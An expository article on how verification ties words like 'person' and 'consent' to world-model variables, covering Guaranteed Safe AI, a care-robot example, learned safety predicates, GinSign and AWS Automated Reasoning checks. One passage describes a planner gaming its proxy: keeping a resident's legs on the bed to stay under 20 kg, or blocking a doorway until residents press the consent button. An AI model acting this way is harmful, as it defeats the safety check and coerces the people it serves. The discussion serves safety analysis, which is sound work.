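# Grounding lay terms like "person", "harm" and "consent" in world-model variables

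## How a word is tied to a variable in a formal model

In the formal verification of machines, grounding is the rule that specifies in which states of a mathematical model a word applies. Engineers have for decades proved properties of aircraft controllers and microchips before relying on them, and some AI researchers now want comparable proofs for AI systems that act in the open world. The rules to be proved are usually in ordinary language, such as "do no harm" or "do not touch a person without consent", but a proof uses symbols and numbers. Before anyone can prove that a robot never harms a person, somebody has to define which sensor readings, positions and records count as a person, and which changes in them count as harm. The definition is often just a threshold on a sensor or one line in a configuration file, but it determines whom the rule protects, so it concerns lawyers and the people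 affected as much as engineers.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this programme its name and most of its vocabulary. It calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and it should encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

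A policy π is the rule by which the system picks its next action from everything it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because some events, including human behaviour, can't be given exact probabilities. A specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong.

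These formulas contain no ordinary words. "Person" and "harm" enter through how someone has written ψ, and a reader who sees only the resulting number cannot recover that choice. The usual allowance for error covers only wrong predictions. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An error rate of one in a thousand over a hundred steps therefore still leaves about 90 per cent. But even if the model predicts a child's weight to the gram, the child can go unprotected if the specification counts nobody under 20 kilograms as a person.

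### States, predicates and labels

A state of a world model assigns a value to each of its state variables. For a robot that moves people in a care home, the variables might be the load on its arm in kilograms, whether that load is warm, and whether someone has pressed the bedside button. A predicate is a property that is true or false in each state. The labelling function gives the set of predicates that are true in each state. It is usually written L: X → 2^AP, where X is the set of states, AP is the set of predicates (logicians call them atomic propositions) and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. Grounding a word means writing the part of L that concerns it.

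Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, use the example of a robot on an office floor. Eight propositions describe where the robot may be: room, closet, office, kitchen, lab, epoxy, wifi and charger. The labelling function divides the floor plan into regions within which the same propositions hold, so the robot's movement produces a sequence of labels, such as {lab, charger, wifi}, then {lab, wifi}, then {kitchen, wifi}. A formula in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", specifies which sequences are acceptable. For example, "always within wifi range" becomes G wifi, where G stands for "globally". A threshold turns a continuous variable into a predicate: wifi holds wherever the distance to the router is at most the router's range.

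Few people would disagree about where the kitchen ends, since walls mark it. But Tumova and colleagues also give "The robot is at a safe distance from a human" as a possible atomic proposition, alongside "There is a cup on the table". In the logic, both are letters that are either true or false. To write the labelling function for the safe distance, someone needs variables for the position of every human nearby, a test for what is a human, and a minimum distance in metres.

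Research on robot planning commonly starts after words have been tied to variables. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) assumes a known labelling function, which specifies which terms from a fixed vocabulary hold in each state. Work on translating English into temporal logic starts with the words and faces the same gap. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) gives the example that a sensor must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle. The requirement is clear, but translating it into the right formula requires knowing which letter denotes calibration. The paper therefore uses a glossary that pairs each letter with a description, such as "lane departure detected". The glossary links letters to phrases but does not specify in which states a lane departure has occurred. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) points out that a formula cannot be tested against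 a system until its propositions refer to concrete predicates over the system's states.

Software engineers knew of this difficulty well before anyone proposed it as an AI safety problem. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, observed that the meanings of words like "sale" and "payment" vary from speaker to speaker. Even when everyone agrees on what a term means, it can be hard to decide whether it applies, for example whether a cancelled flight is a flight. He wrote that we may be unsure whether one car hit another in a traffic incident, but not whether somebody hit a key on a keyboard, because keyboard makers designed keyboards to remove that doubt. He advised taking as basic terms only things that people can recognise reliably, and defining everything else from them. Male, female and parent, for example, are enough to define all kinship terms, including second cousin. The University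 of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary taken from an article by Pamela Zave and Jackson, calls the informal description of what a basic term refers to a "designation", and reserves "definition" for a formal construction from existing terms.

The advice has a drawback in safety work. The rule was about consent, and the only advantage of using a button press instead is that it is easier to recognise.

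### Four lifts by a care robot

Suppose a care home gives its robot the rule "never lift a person who has not consented". As a formula, the rule is G (lift ∧ person ⇒ consent), which means that at all times, if the robot is lifting something and it is a person, then there is consent.

| Lift | Who | Warm body | Weight | Registered resident | Button pressed | Form on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
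| A | adult resident | yes | above 20 kg | yes | no | yes |
| B | adult visitor | yes | above 20 kg | no | yes | no |
| C | adult resident | yes | above 20 kg | yes | yes | yes |
| D | visiting child | yes | 18 kg | no | no | no |

An engineer might ground "person" as a warm body above 20 kilograms, which the arm can sense, or as a registered resident, which the office database records. "Consent" might be a press of the button or a signed form on file. All four definitions are defensible, and pairing one for each word gives four versions of the same rule.

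| "Person" | "Consent" | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm body above 20 kg | button press | **flagged** | consented | consented | not a person |
| warm body above 20 kg | form on file | consented | **flagged** | consented | not a person |
| registered resident | button press | **flagged** | not a person | consented | not a person |
| registered resident | form on file | consented | not a person | consented | not a person |

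With the same log and the same formula, the violation is A under the first version, B under the second, and A under the third, while the fourth gives no violation. The first and third versions agree on this log for different reasons. Under one, the visitor passes because she pressed the button, and under the other, because she does not count as a person. No test on these four lifts can distinguish the two versions, but their results will differ the first time the robot lifts a visitor who has not pressed the button. Under the fourth version, a verifier could truthfully certify that a robot satisfies the formula even if it lifts visitors without their consent.

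None of the four versions flags D, the lift that most people would worry about first. Combining the versions cautiously does not help. If a person is anyone who meets either test, and consent requires both the button and the form, the check flags A and B but still misses D, because the child meets neither test for a person. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over several, where a specification is hard to write. If each of the four versions has a weight of one quarter, lift A is a violation with probability one half, B with probability one quarter, and D with probability zero. The distribution covers only the definitions that somebody thought of, and none of them counts the child as a person.

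Jackson's account of requirements helps to locate the fault. He held that a requirement R about the world follows from a specification S of the machine only together with an assertion E about the machine's surroundings, written E, S ⊢ R. Let R be the rule in its everyday sense and let S be "never lift a warm load above 20 kilograms unless somebody has pressed the button". Then E has to include the claims that every person is a warm load above 20 kilograms and that whoever presses the button agrees to the lift. Lift D is a counterexample to the claim about weight. The deduction is still valid and the robot has kept to S, but a premise is false. If the engineer had instead defined "person" as a warm load above 20 kilograms, the proof would not have needed that premise, but the child would be no safer. It is better for auditors if the link between word and sensor is stated as an assumption,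 because a domain expert can then deny it.

To bring D under the rule, the home must either lower the threshold or add a variable to its model, such as age. Sometimes no available variable will do. In Jackson's example, the owner of a passenger lift wants a request cancelled if the passenger who made it gets out early. This requirement is easy to formalise, but ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program can satisfy it without a change to the building.

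### Where groundings come from

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The scale can also be read as showing where words are tied to states of the world model.

| Level | Safety specification | Where words meet states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | nowhere |
| 1 | human judges use their intuitions and preferences | in the judges' heads |
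| 2 | natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | inside the AI, out of sight |
| 3 | hand-written, for a few tractable properties | in definitions that people wrote |
| 4 | logic at the top, neural components for some human concepts | in trained networks |
| 5 | parts that AI writes and humans audit | in definitions that people checked |
| 6 | hand-written, for comprehensive properties | in definitions that people wrote, at great effort |
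| 7 | everything that humans might want, in all contexts | in a complete encoding |

One way to ground a word is to write its definition by hand. Anyone can read the definition, argue with it and notice whom it leaves out, such as a child, and a threshold on a number is among the easiest things for a verifier to check. This is harder for vague words. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because in some cases it is controversial whether a person has been harmed. A formal definition must still return true, false or a number in those cases, so its writer has to take a side. Causal definitions of harm exist, and the appendix to their paper offers one as a starting point. A definition also needs a world model that contains the relevant facts. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about someone's life, and the definition cannot be applied in a model that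 lacks them. The paper's sketch of a household robot has a similar gap. Its specification includes ensuring that no harm comes to humans, but its world model consists of home layouts, household tasks and constraints on the robot, with no humans. The sketch is only a few lines long, but a care home could not use it without adding variables for people.

A proxy is an easily measured variable that stands in for a property the model cannot observe, as the button does for consent. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can agree with our judgements of harm in normal situations but diverge from them once a system optimises for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the care robot's planner earns credit for every completed lift that raises no flag. It might find that if a resident's legs stay on the mattress, the arm carries less than 20 kilograms and the load then doesn't count as a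 person. It might also find that residents press the button if the robot blocks the doorway until they do. The planner needs no malice or model of consent to find these plans, only a search. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to have an upper limit, so that a system can satisfy them completely and has no reason to push further. That removes the incentive to drive a measure ever higher, but one plan with a reading of 19 kilograms already satisfies the rule in full. They therefore conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to hold up against a system that plans well.

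Another response is to draw the boundary too widely on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues describe conservative predicates, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. An extreme example is requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. In the care home, a conservative grounding of "person" would be any warm load, and lift D would then raise a flag under either reading of consent. This suits a verifier because people can disagree about where personhood starts, as long as they agree that it lies inside the boundary. The drawback is that the robot would also refuse harmless tasks, such as carrying laundry still warm from the dryer, because laundry can't press a button to consent.

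*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proves a lower limit on the share of safe actions that some safety filters must refuse. These filters are programs that block a robot's unsafe actions, and the proof covers those that work on a compressed description of the scene. Some safe actions look exactly like unsafe ones in that description, and the paper calls their share of all safe actions the overlap. A filter that refuses every unsafe action in the log must also refuse at least that share of the safe ones. For example, suppose 15 of every 100 harmless lifts are warm laundry in the weight range of small children, and the robot has only warmth and weight to go by. To protect every child, the filter must refuse at least 15 per cent of the harmless lifts. The robot needs another variable to lower that figure, because a better threshold cannot.

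### Learning the predicate from examples

At level 4 of the scale, people write the rule in logic, and a neural network learns from examples which states satisfy the rule's predicates. This approach now attracts more work in robotics than any other. It is useful for conditions that people easily recognise but struggle to define. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives the example of spilling a liquid, which is hard to express as a function of conventional state variables but which a classifier can learn to detect from labelled examples.

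*Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes NEUPRO, a system of this kind. An object detector finds the items in a camera image, and a small network gives each predicate a value between 0 and 1. For "and" the system multiplies the values, so if "holding scissors" and "close to a person" are both 0.9, the unsafe condition has a value of 0.81. For "or" it takes a smoothed maximum. Training requires only labels for whether a scene satisfies a rule, and the error signal passes back through the logic to the predicates. When NEUPRO classifies a scene as unsafe, an inspector can see which predicates were responsible, which an ordinary classifier does not reveal. Across all seven tasks in the paper's own robot image dataset, it classified 92 per cent of scenes correctly, against 55 per cent for the better of two general vision-language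 models.

A score of 92 per cent falls well short of the definition a verifier needs. The evidence for the single predicates is weaker, since the authors tested each on only five images. A predicate that errs on one image in five would get all five right about a third of the time. The authors acknowledge that the system has no information about objects the detector misses, and that a danger may pass unnoticed if nobody wrote a rule for it. The system also works from single still images, whereas consent and harm depend on what happened earlier.

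A learned predicate can also fail because a learned world model lacks the information the predicate depends on. Such a model often has no named variables. It compresses camera images into latent variables, numbers learned for their use in prediction, and a classifier uses these to label states as safe or unsafe. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 degrees Celsius. With both an infrared and an ordinary camera, the safety filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it failed 85 per cent of the time, because colour images carry little information about temperature. Classifier accuracy was only a weak sign of the problem. A simple classifier on the colour images was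 right 87 per cent of the time, although those images supplied only about 22 per cent of the information needed to determine the safe-or-unsafe label, compared with 80 per cent for infrared.

Kim and colleagues note that when an expert chooses the state variables, the model at least includes a variable for a temperature that no sensor measures, though its value is uncertain. A learned state space may leave that temperature out altogether. The labels were defined by hand. "Overheated" meant that the average brightness of the wax region in the infrared image was above 0.75, and "spilled" meant more than five visible grains of rice. The network learned to imitate these hand-made groundings.

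Learned safety filters can mistake unsafe situations for safe ones when they operate outside their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model whose training data contained no example of the robot entering a certain failure region. The model predicted overly optimistic outcomes there, so the filter let the robot proceed. A hand-written threshold could also be wrong, but its errors would be consistent.

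### The symbol grounding problem

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "grounding" for an older and broader question. John Searle imagined a man who manipulates Chinese symbols by rule without understanding them, and Stevan Harnad turned this into the research problem of how a token such as "cat" can be about cats if a system defines it only through other tokens. *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) proposes auditing how far a system's symbols are grounded, rather than asking whether they are. The audit fixes a context, a type of meaning, the disturbances the system should withstand, and a population of situations to judge it against. It then checks whether the mechanisms that link symbols to meanings are inside the agent, whether individual symbols keep their meaning, whether the system's meanings match the intended ones and do so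 because that match brought success, whether small disturbances cause only small errors, and whether the meaning of a phrase comes systematically from its parts.

A labelling function fails the first of these tests because an engineer stipulated it from outside, which Quigley and Maynard compare to consulting a translator while claiming to speak Klingon. But verification doesn't require the care robot to understand "person". The home needs to know what the proof covers, and a stipulation that people can read is better for that than an understanding they cannot inspect. The checks on matching and on disturbance still apply, and they are more demanding than a single accuracy figure. The weight test for "person" matches the intended meaning on lifts A, B and C but fails on D, and it would also fail on A if the resident's legs stayed on the bed. So far the framework is more useful for describing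 groundings than for measuring them, because it assumes a measure of distance between meanings without saying what that measure would be in practice.

### Three questions to put to a grounding

In the care home, nobody had trouble with the English sentence until someone had to choose between a button and a form. So it makes sense to ask what ambiguity any grounding added to the sentence, and which people or cases are classified differently when one defensible reading replaces another.

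It is also worth finding out who chose how to tie the word to a variable. Ye and colleagues take their rules as given because, in their words, "the normative decision must always come from the responsible institution". But in their own system, the people who labelled the training images made part of that decision. For example, the rule may forbid sharp objects close to a person, while the labellers settled what counts as "close". In the care home, the person who chose could be the engineer who set the threshold at 20 kilograms, the maker of the load sensor, or the clerk who keeps the register.

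A definition may need revision when the model changes. If the home replaces the load sensor with a camera that estimates age and posture, the old definition refers to a variable that no longer exists, and the single state "warm, 18 kilograms" splits into a sleeping child, a dog and a basket of laundry. The theory of sound abstraction gives conditions under which a proof about the coarse model carries over to the detailed one. Those conditions concern how the two models move from state to state, so somebody must still decide which of the new states count as a person.

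## Software that matches phrases to variables: GinSign and Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

In the care home, an engineer matched "person" and "consent" to variables by hand. Software can now propose such matches by taking a sentence and a list of variables and picking the variables that fit the words. GinSign, a research system for robot instructions, does the simplest version of this. Amazon sells a related service that checks chatbot answers against company rules, in which language models also write the list of variables.

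### Lifting, translation and grounding

GinSign writes its formulas in linear temporal logic, the kind of logic in which "always within wifi range" became G wifi. It also uses F for "eventually", so F p is true of a run of the system if p holds at some moment during that run.

English and colleagues, who built GinSign, split the task of turning a sentence into a formula into lifting, translation and grounding. Their example is "Eventually pick up the package from room A." Lifting replaces the words that refer to something in the system with a placeholder, giving "Eventually prop1". Translation turns this into the formula F prop1. Grounding then replaces the placeholder with entries from the system's signature, the fixed list of types, predicates and named objects that formulas may use. Here the signature has two types (room and object), one predicate (pick_up, which takes an object and a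 room) and two named objects (package1 and roomA), so the finished formula is F pick_up(package1, roomA).

Many earlier translators stop before grounding. For "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping", they return F(prop1 ∧ F prop2), which fits any two-step errand. In the robot's signature, the bookbag is named backpack and shipping is named loading_dock.

GinSign uses existing models for lifting and translation and adds the grounding step. BERT, a small language model that classifies text, takes the phrase and a list of candidates as input and selects one candidate. Because the list is part of the input, an engineer can swap in another signature without retraining the model. GinSign splits lists longer than 20 entries into groups of 20, then runs the model again on the candidates selected from each group.

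GinSign first picks a predicate, then the objects it takes. One test signature, for a warehouse, has 5 predicates, 80 items and 2 locations. Deliver takes an item and a location, pickup and search take an item, and get_help and idle take nothing. That makes 322 possible propositions, 160 of them deliveries. GinSign chooses among the 5 predicates, then among the 80 items and, for a delivery, between the 2 locations, so it compares at most 87 options. The types also rule out invalid propositions, such as delivering a location to an item.

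The warehouse signature allows the robot to deliver a person to a shelf. It classifies "person" as an item, so pickup(person) is as well formed as pickup(pizza). The warehouse is one of three domains in VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that English and colleagues had built earlier and used to test GinSign, and each domain classifies "person" differently.

| Domain | Predicates | Named objects | Where "person" stands | Lang2LTL | GinSign |
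|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Light | 4 | 175 | a type whose members are person, pedestrian, jaywalker and cyclist | 73.6% | 98.3% |
| Search and Rescue | 7 | 44 | a type with 14 members, such as injured_civilian and safe_hostile | 59.0% | 93.4% |
| Warehouse | 5 | 82 | one of 80 items, between parking_meter and pizza | 38.8% | 95.0% |

The percentages measure grounded logical equivalence, the share of sentences for which the formula is logically equivalent to the right answer and every placeholder has the right entry. GinSign averages 95.5 per cent over the three domains, the paper's headline figure. Lang2LTL, an earlier system, grounds a phrase by finding the entry with the most similar numerical representation. When the scoring ignored grounding, Lang2LTL got every formula right in all three domains, so all its errors come from tying phrases to the wrong entries.

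English and colleagues also compared GinSign's grounding step with general language models. GinSign found the right predicate every time, while GPT-4o scored between 82 and 95 per cent. Matching objects was harder. GinSign scored 94.2 per cent in the warehouse and GPT-4o 70.3, but GPT-4o was ahead in Search and Rescue, by 95.1 to 91.1. Stronger models than the three tested (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4o) were available when the paper came out, so the results are weak evidence about what current models can do.

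Most errors came from the warehouse, where the sentences refer to items by many different names. When English and colleagues left the warehouse out of training and then tested on it, the jointly trained model picked the right object 97.1 per cent of the time, but its F1 score, which counts both missed and false matches, was only 65.4 per cent. A gap of that size usually means a model gets the common entries right and the rare ones wrong. That would be a problem for safety rules, which often concern rare cases.

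### A right answer for every phrase

The benchmark supplies a complete list of predicates and objects, and a correct entry for every phrase. A high score therefore means that GinSign can match phrases to their entries, such as "bookbag" to "backpack". It doesn't measure how GinSign handles words that have no counterpart in the list, such as "harm".

The warehouse signature can express only part of the care home's rule, "never lift a person who has not consented". "Lift a person" can become pickup(person), but no entry corresponds to "has consented". English and colleagues define grounding as a total function, so every placeholder must still receive an entry. The candidates are deliver, pickup, search, get_help and idle. If the model chose get_help, the result would be G(pickup(person) ⇒ get_help), under which the robot may lift anyone as long as it is calling for help. The formula is well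 formed and a verifier could check it. English and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a fixed signature and that their benchmark may not reflect larger or changing systems. They suggest letting the software ask people or look things up when the list is large. When a word is missing from the list, the software instead needs a way to report that nothing fits.

Even a correct match only links a phrase to a name. GinSign can match a phrase to pickup(person), but it can't determine whether the 18-kilogram child counts as a person.

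Written descriptions give the software more information than names alone. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* reads a glossary entry for each proposition along with the sentence. It produced a formula equivalent to the reference answer for 27.8 per cent of test sentences, but only 19.3 per cent when the researchers removed the descriptions. These figures aren't comparable with GinSign's 95.5 per cent, because the test sentences come from thirteen fields, including medical devices and finance, and some formulas are nested 22 levels deep.

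The system also rejects any formula that is contradictory or true of every possible run, since neither can be what a requirement meant. Of the wrong formulas, 71.6 per cent passed both checks. The researchers examined 100 of these by hand. In 41 the logical operators had the wrong scope, and in 28 the system had confused similar temporal operators, such as "until" and "weak until". Another 26 involved a wrong, missing or invented proposition, or a failure to use the glossary. Logical checks can't catch errors of this last kind, because a formula can be consistent even if it uses the wrong variable.

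### Typed variables and the checks on a chatbot's answer

Automated Reasoning checks are a feature of Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers AI models to other companies. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into a policy made up of logical rules and the variables they use. When a chatbot answers a question about the handbook, the feature checks the answer against the policy.

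Every variable has a name, a type and a description in plain language, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains. The type may be true-or-false, a whole number, a decimal number or a choice from a fixed set of values. In AWS's running example, the variables are isFullTime, tenureMonths and eligibleForParentalLeave, and the rule is that full-time employees with more than 12 months of tenure are eligible for parental leave.

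Suppose an employee says she works full-time and joined 18 months ago, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. In the translation step, language models turn the question into premises, isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the answer into a claim, eligibleForParentalLeave = true. In the logical step, a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, confirms that the claim follows from the premises and the rule. Only the logical step has a mathematical guarantee. If the translation is wrong, the solver still reasons correctly, but about formulas that don't match what the employee or the chatbot said.

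The service returns one of seven findings for each claim.

| Finding | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | the claim follows from the rules and the premises | full-time, 18 months, "you are eligible" |
| INVALID | the claim contradicts the rules and the premises | full-time, 18 months, "you are not eligible" |
| SATISFIABLE | the claim is consistent with them but does not follow | full-time, tenure not stated, "you are eligible" |
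| IMPOSSIBLE | the premises contradict each other or the rules | "I'm full-time and also part-time" |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | the language models' translations do not agree closely enough | "2 years", translated as 2 and as 24 |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | part or all of the text matches no variable | a question about the canteen |
| TOO_COMPLEX | the text or its translation is too long or intricate | an answer many pages long |

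The rule above specifies who is eligible for leave but not who is ineligible. So if the chatbot tells a full-time employee with six months of tenure that she isn't eligible, the finding is SATISFIABLE. Most readers of a handbook would take "if you have worked here for more than 12 months" to exclude newer staff. To get that reading, someone has to add a rule that full-time employees with 12 months or less are not eligible, which is one of the repairs in AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*.

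### How a clear sentence becomes ambiguous

AWS documents several cases in which the list of variables makes a plain sentence ambiguous. In one, an employee asks, "I've been working here for 2 years. Am I eligible for parental leave?" The description of tenureMonths is "How long the employee has worked." One translation sets the variable to 24 and another to 2, because the variable counts months but its description omits the unit. The solver can prove that a full-time employee is eligible if tenureMonths is 24, but not if it is 2.

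In another case the policy has two variables for the same thing, tenureMonths and monthsOfService. One translation of "2 years of service" sets tenureMonths to 24, and another sets monthsOfService to 24. Both are reasonable, but if the rule mentions only tenureMonths, the solver can't determine eligibility from the second. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* notes that overlapping variables produce this finding "even with clear, unambiguous input text".

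The remedy is to merge the two variables and write a longer description. AWS's improved description defines tenureMonths as the number of complete months of continuous employment, with instructions to convert years to months and to enter 0 for new hires. AWS calls variable descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy.

A longer description can also change what a rule means, even if the handbook's wording and the formula stay the same. According to AWS's model description of isFullTime, the software should set the variable to true when users mention working 40 or more hours a week and to false when they mention fewer. This removes the ambiguity, but it also defines full-time work, which a handbook may define differently or not at all. If an employer treats 38 hours as full time, an employee who mentions her 38 hours becomes part-time in the model, and the service can no longer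 confirm that she is entitled to leave.

The choice of variable type can also exclude people. AWS warns against a customerType variable that must be either VETERAN or TEACHER, because it can't represent a customer who is both. Two separate true-or-false variables solve that problem. In either design, somebody has decided which facts about a customer the policy includes.

### Agreement between translations as a test for ambiguity

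To detect ambiguity, the service has several language models translate the same text and compares the results. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors work at AWS, describes the method. Suppose three models each return a set of translations, one of which is the pair ⟨P, C⟩, with premises P and claim C. The confidence in that pair is the share of the three models whose translation entails "if P then C" without also making P impossible. Without the second condition, a contradictory translation would support every claim, because anything follows from an impossible premise. If two models conclude that a visitor may enter a park and one concludes that she may not, the confidences are 2/3 and 1/3. By default, the service requires a confidence of 3/3.

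The service compares the meaning of the translations, so it treats logically equivalent formulas as agreeing even if they look different. When the translations differ in meaning, it returns up to two of them, with a situation in which they give different results. This would have helped in the care home, where two versions of the rule gave the same results for all four logged lifts. A solver searches all the states that the variables allow, so it can find the case of a visitor who hasn't pressed the button even if the log doesn't include one.

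The method can find only differences that the variables can express. If the care home's only variable for "person" were "warm body above 20 kilograms", three models would translate the word identically with full confidence, and the method would miss the child. Agreement also doesn't prove that a translation is right. Language models with similar training may make the same mistake, and a vague description could lead all three to write 2 for two years.

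AWS gives an example of a missing variable: "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether it is genuine, the service may find the claim VALID. A VALID finding covers only the parts of the text that the service could translate. Unlike GinSign, the service can report what it couldn't translate, and it would probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise. AWS advises customers to treat untranslated text as a warning. This works as long as the customer's program reads that list and doesn't pass on every answer marked VALID.

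Agreement between translations is also used to train models. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes grouping a large model's translations by logical equivalence, measuring how much they vary, and using the result to choose training data for a smaller model. The smaller model costs between a fifth and a twentieth as much to run. If it learns to reproduce the larger model's most common reading, its translations may agree more often even when the sentences are no clearer, which would make disagreement a weaker sign of ambiguity.

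### Soundness and refusals

The solver is useful once the variables are right. Bayless and colleagues give the example of a park whose admission price depends on season, age, credits and tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can get in during the low season, and a chatbot says no. The service finds that this answer doesn't follow from the pricing rules. She can get in by buying 15 credits for $9, which lowers her discount to 25 per cent, and paying the remaining $23.125 in cash. With 10 per cent tax, the total is about $35.34. Two versions of Claude, acting as judges, had accepted the chatbot's answer.

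The published tests measure the whole pipeline, including translation. In a later version of *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues tested 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents three times each, for 1,689 decisions. Language models had written the policies, and no human had corrected them. The service approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. The paper defines soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, which gives 99.4 per cent. The service approved 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9 per cent. In the 2025 version, soundness was 99.2 per cent and the service approved 15.6 per cent of valid answers.

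A system can raise its soundness in this sense by approving fewer answers, and a filter that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. An and colleagues acknowledge this, but they chose the measure because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. For an employee whose answer has just been approved, the share of approvals that were wrong is more relevant. For Amazon's service, that share was 10 in 179, or about one in eighteen. When three language-model judges had to agree, they approved 396 answers and got 30 wrong, or about one in thirteen. An approval from Amazon's service was therefore somewhat more reliable than one from the judges, but much of the gap in soundness comes from the service approving fewer than half as many answers. Another advantage of the service is that it can show which rules led to the result.

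Much of the service's caution comes from requiring several translations to agree. With a single translation, it approved 317 valid answers and 27 invalid ones. With three translations that had to match, it approved 169 valid answers and 10 invalid ones, so the requirement removed 17 wrong approvals but also 148 right ones. An and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile in regulated industries, where a chatbot that promises a customer too much can cause harm, and where a refused answer can be revised or sent to a human. In a separate test on the policies of six businesses, a language model revised the rejected answers using the service's feedback, and the share of valid answers rose from 9 to 46 per cent in three rounds. Revision worked less well for ambiguous and untranslatable answers, because the problem was often missing or overlapping variables.

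An and colleagues made the invalid answers in the main test by deleting conditions, reversing conclusions or combining contradictory ones, and they acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes. The figure of 99.4 per cent therefore measures how well the service recognises these alterations in documents of this kind, not whether the variables match what the documents' writers meant.

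### Who approves the wording

Bayless and colleagues' case study of Ryanair's refund policy shows how much human interpretation can matter. The policy offers a refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether a passenger who waited and flew anyway qualifies. The policy is also unclear about what happens if a relevant death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. After several hours of human revision, soundness on 62 test questions rose from 96.8 to 100 per cent, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent. About a third of the questions had played no part in the revision. The researchers concluded that clearing up ambiguities requires human input, since "only humans with authority can provide the definitive interpretation of what was intended".

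Large documents make that hard. When the researchers ran the service on a 274-page document, it produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. The software splits the text into passages, translates each one and merges variables whose descriptions score as similar on a numerical measure. It therefore uses a similarity threshold to make the first decision about whether "dependant" on page 12 and "family member" on page 200 refer to the same people, though that may be a legal question. To help reviewers, AWS provides a report that links each rule and variable to the statements it came from, which staff without training in logic can read. Reviewing the variables at one minute each would still take almost 33 hours.

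In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced two tools that automate more of the work of improving a policy. One takes test questions that a company has written, with their expected results, and works out changes that would make the policy pass them. The other rewrites variable descriptions and type definitions to make ambiguous translations rarer.

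Test questions record what someone at the company thought the answers should be, although a policy can pass them all and still be wrong about a case nobody included. The command that AWS documents for reducing ambiguity passes only the current policy definition, so it adds no evidence about what the handbook's authors intended. If isFullTime has a vague description, a language model can make it definite by writing in 40 hours or 35, and the three translations will agree either way.

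The company still has to approve the proposed changes. In the web interface, someone with access to the account reads them and clicks "Accept changes". AWS instructs programmers using the command line to retrieve the new definition and review it before updating the draft. The documentation doesn't specify that the reviewer should be the handbook's author, a lawyer, or anyone else with authority over the handbook's meaning. A reviewer trying to clear failed tests may see a change in a description as a technical fix.

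The employees whose questions the software translates don't see the variable descriptions or vote on them, although Dalrymple and colleagues wanted safety specifications to follow collective deliberation where possible. Their only chance to influence a translation comes while they are using the chatbot. AWS advises companies to ask the user for clarification when a translation is ambiguous, so an employee may get to explain that by "2 years" she meant 24 months. The ambiguity tool makes such questions rarer. That saves time on unit conversions, but for a word like "full-time" it means that a language model proposes the definition, an administrator accepts it, and an employee who works 38 hours a week is never asked.

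## "Person": the Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group of the ride-hailing company Uber. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software tracked her until the car hit her but never labelled her a pedestrian. Unlike the care home, which defined "person" by a fixed threshold, Uber's software could change an object's label from one moment to the next, and each label came with assumptions about how the object would move.

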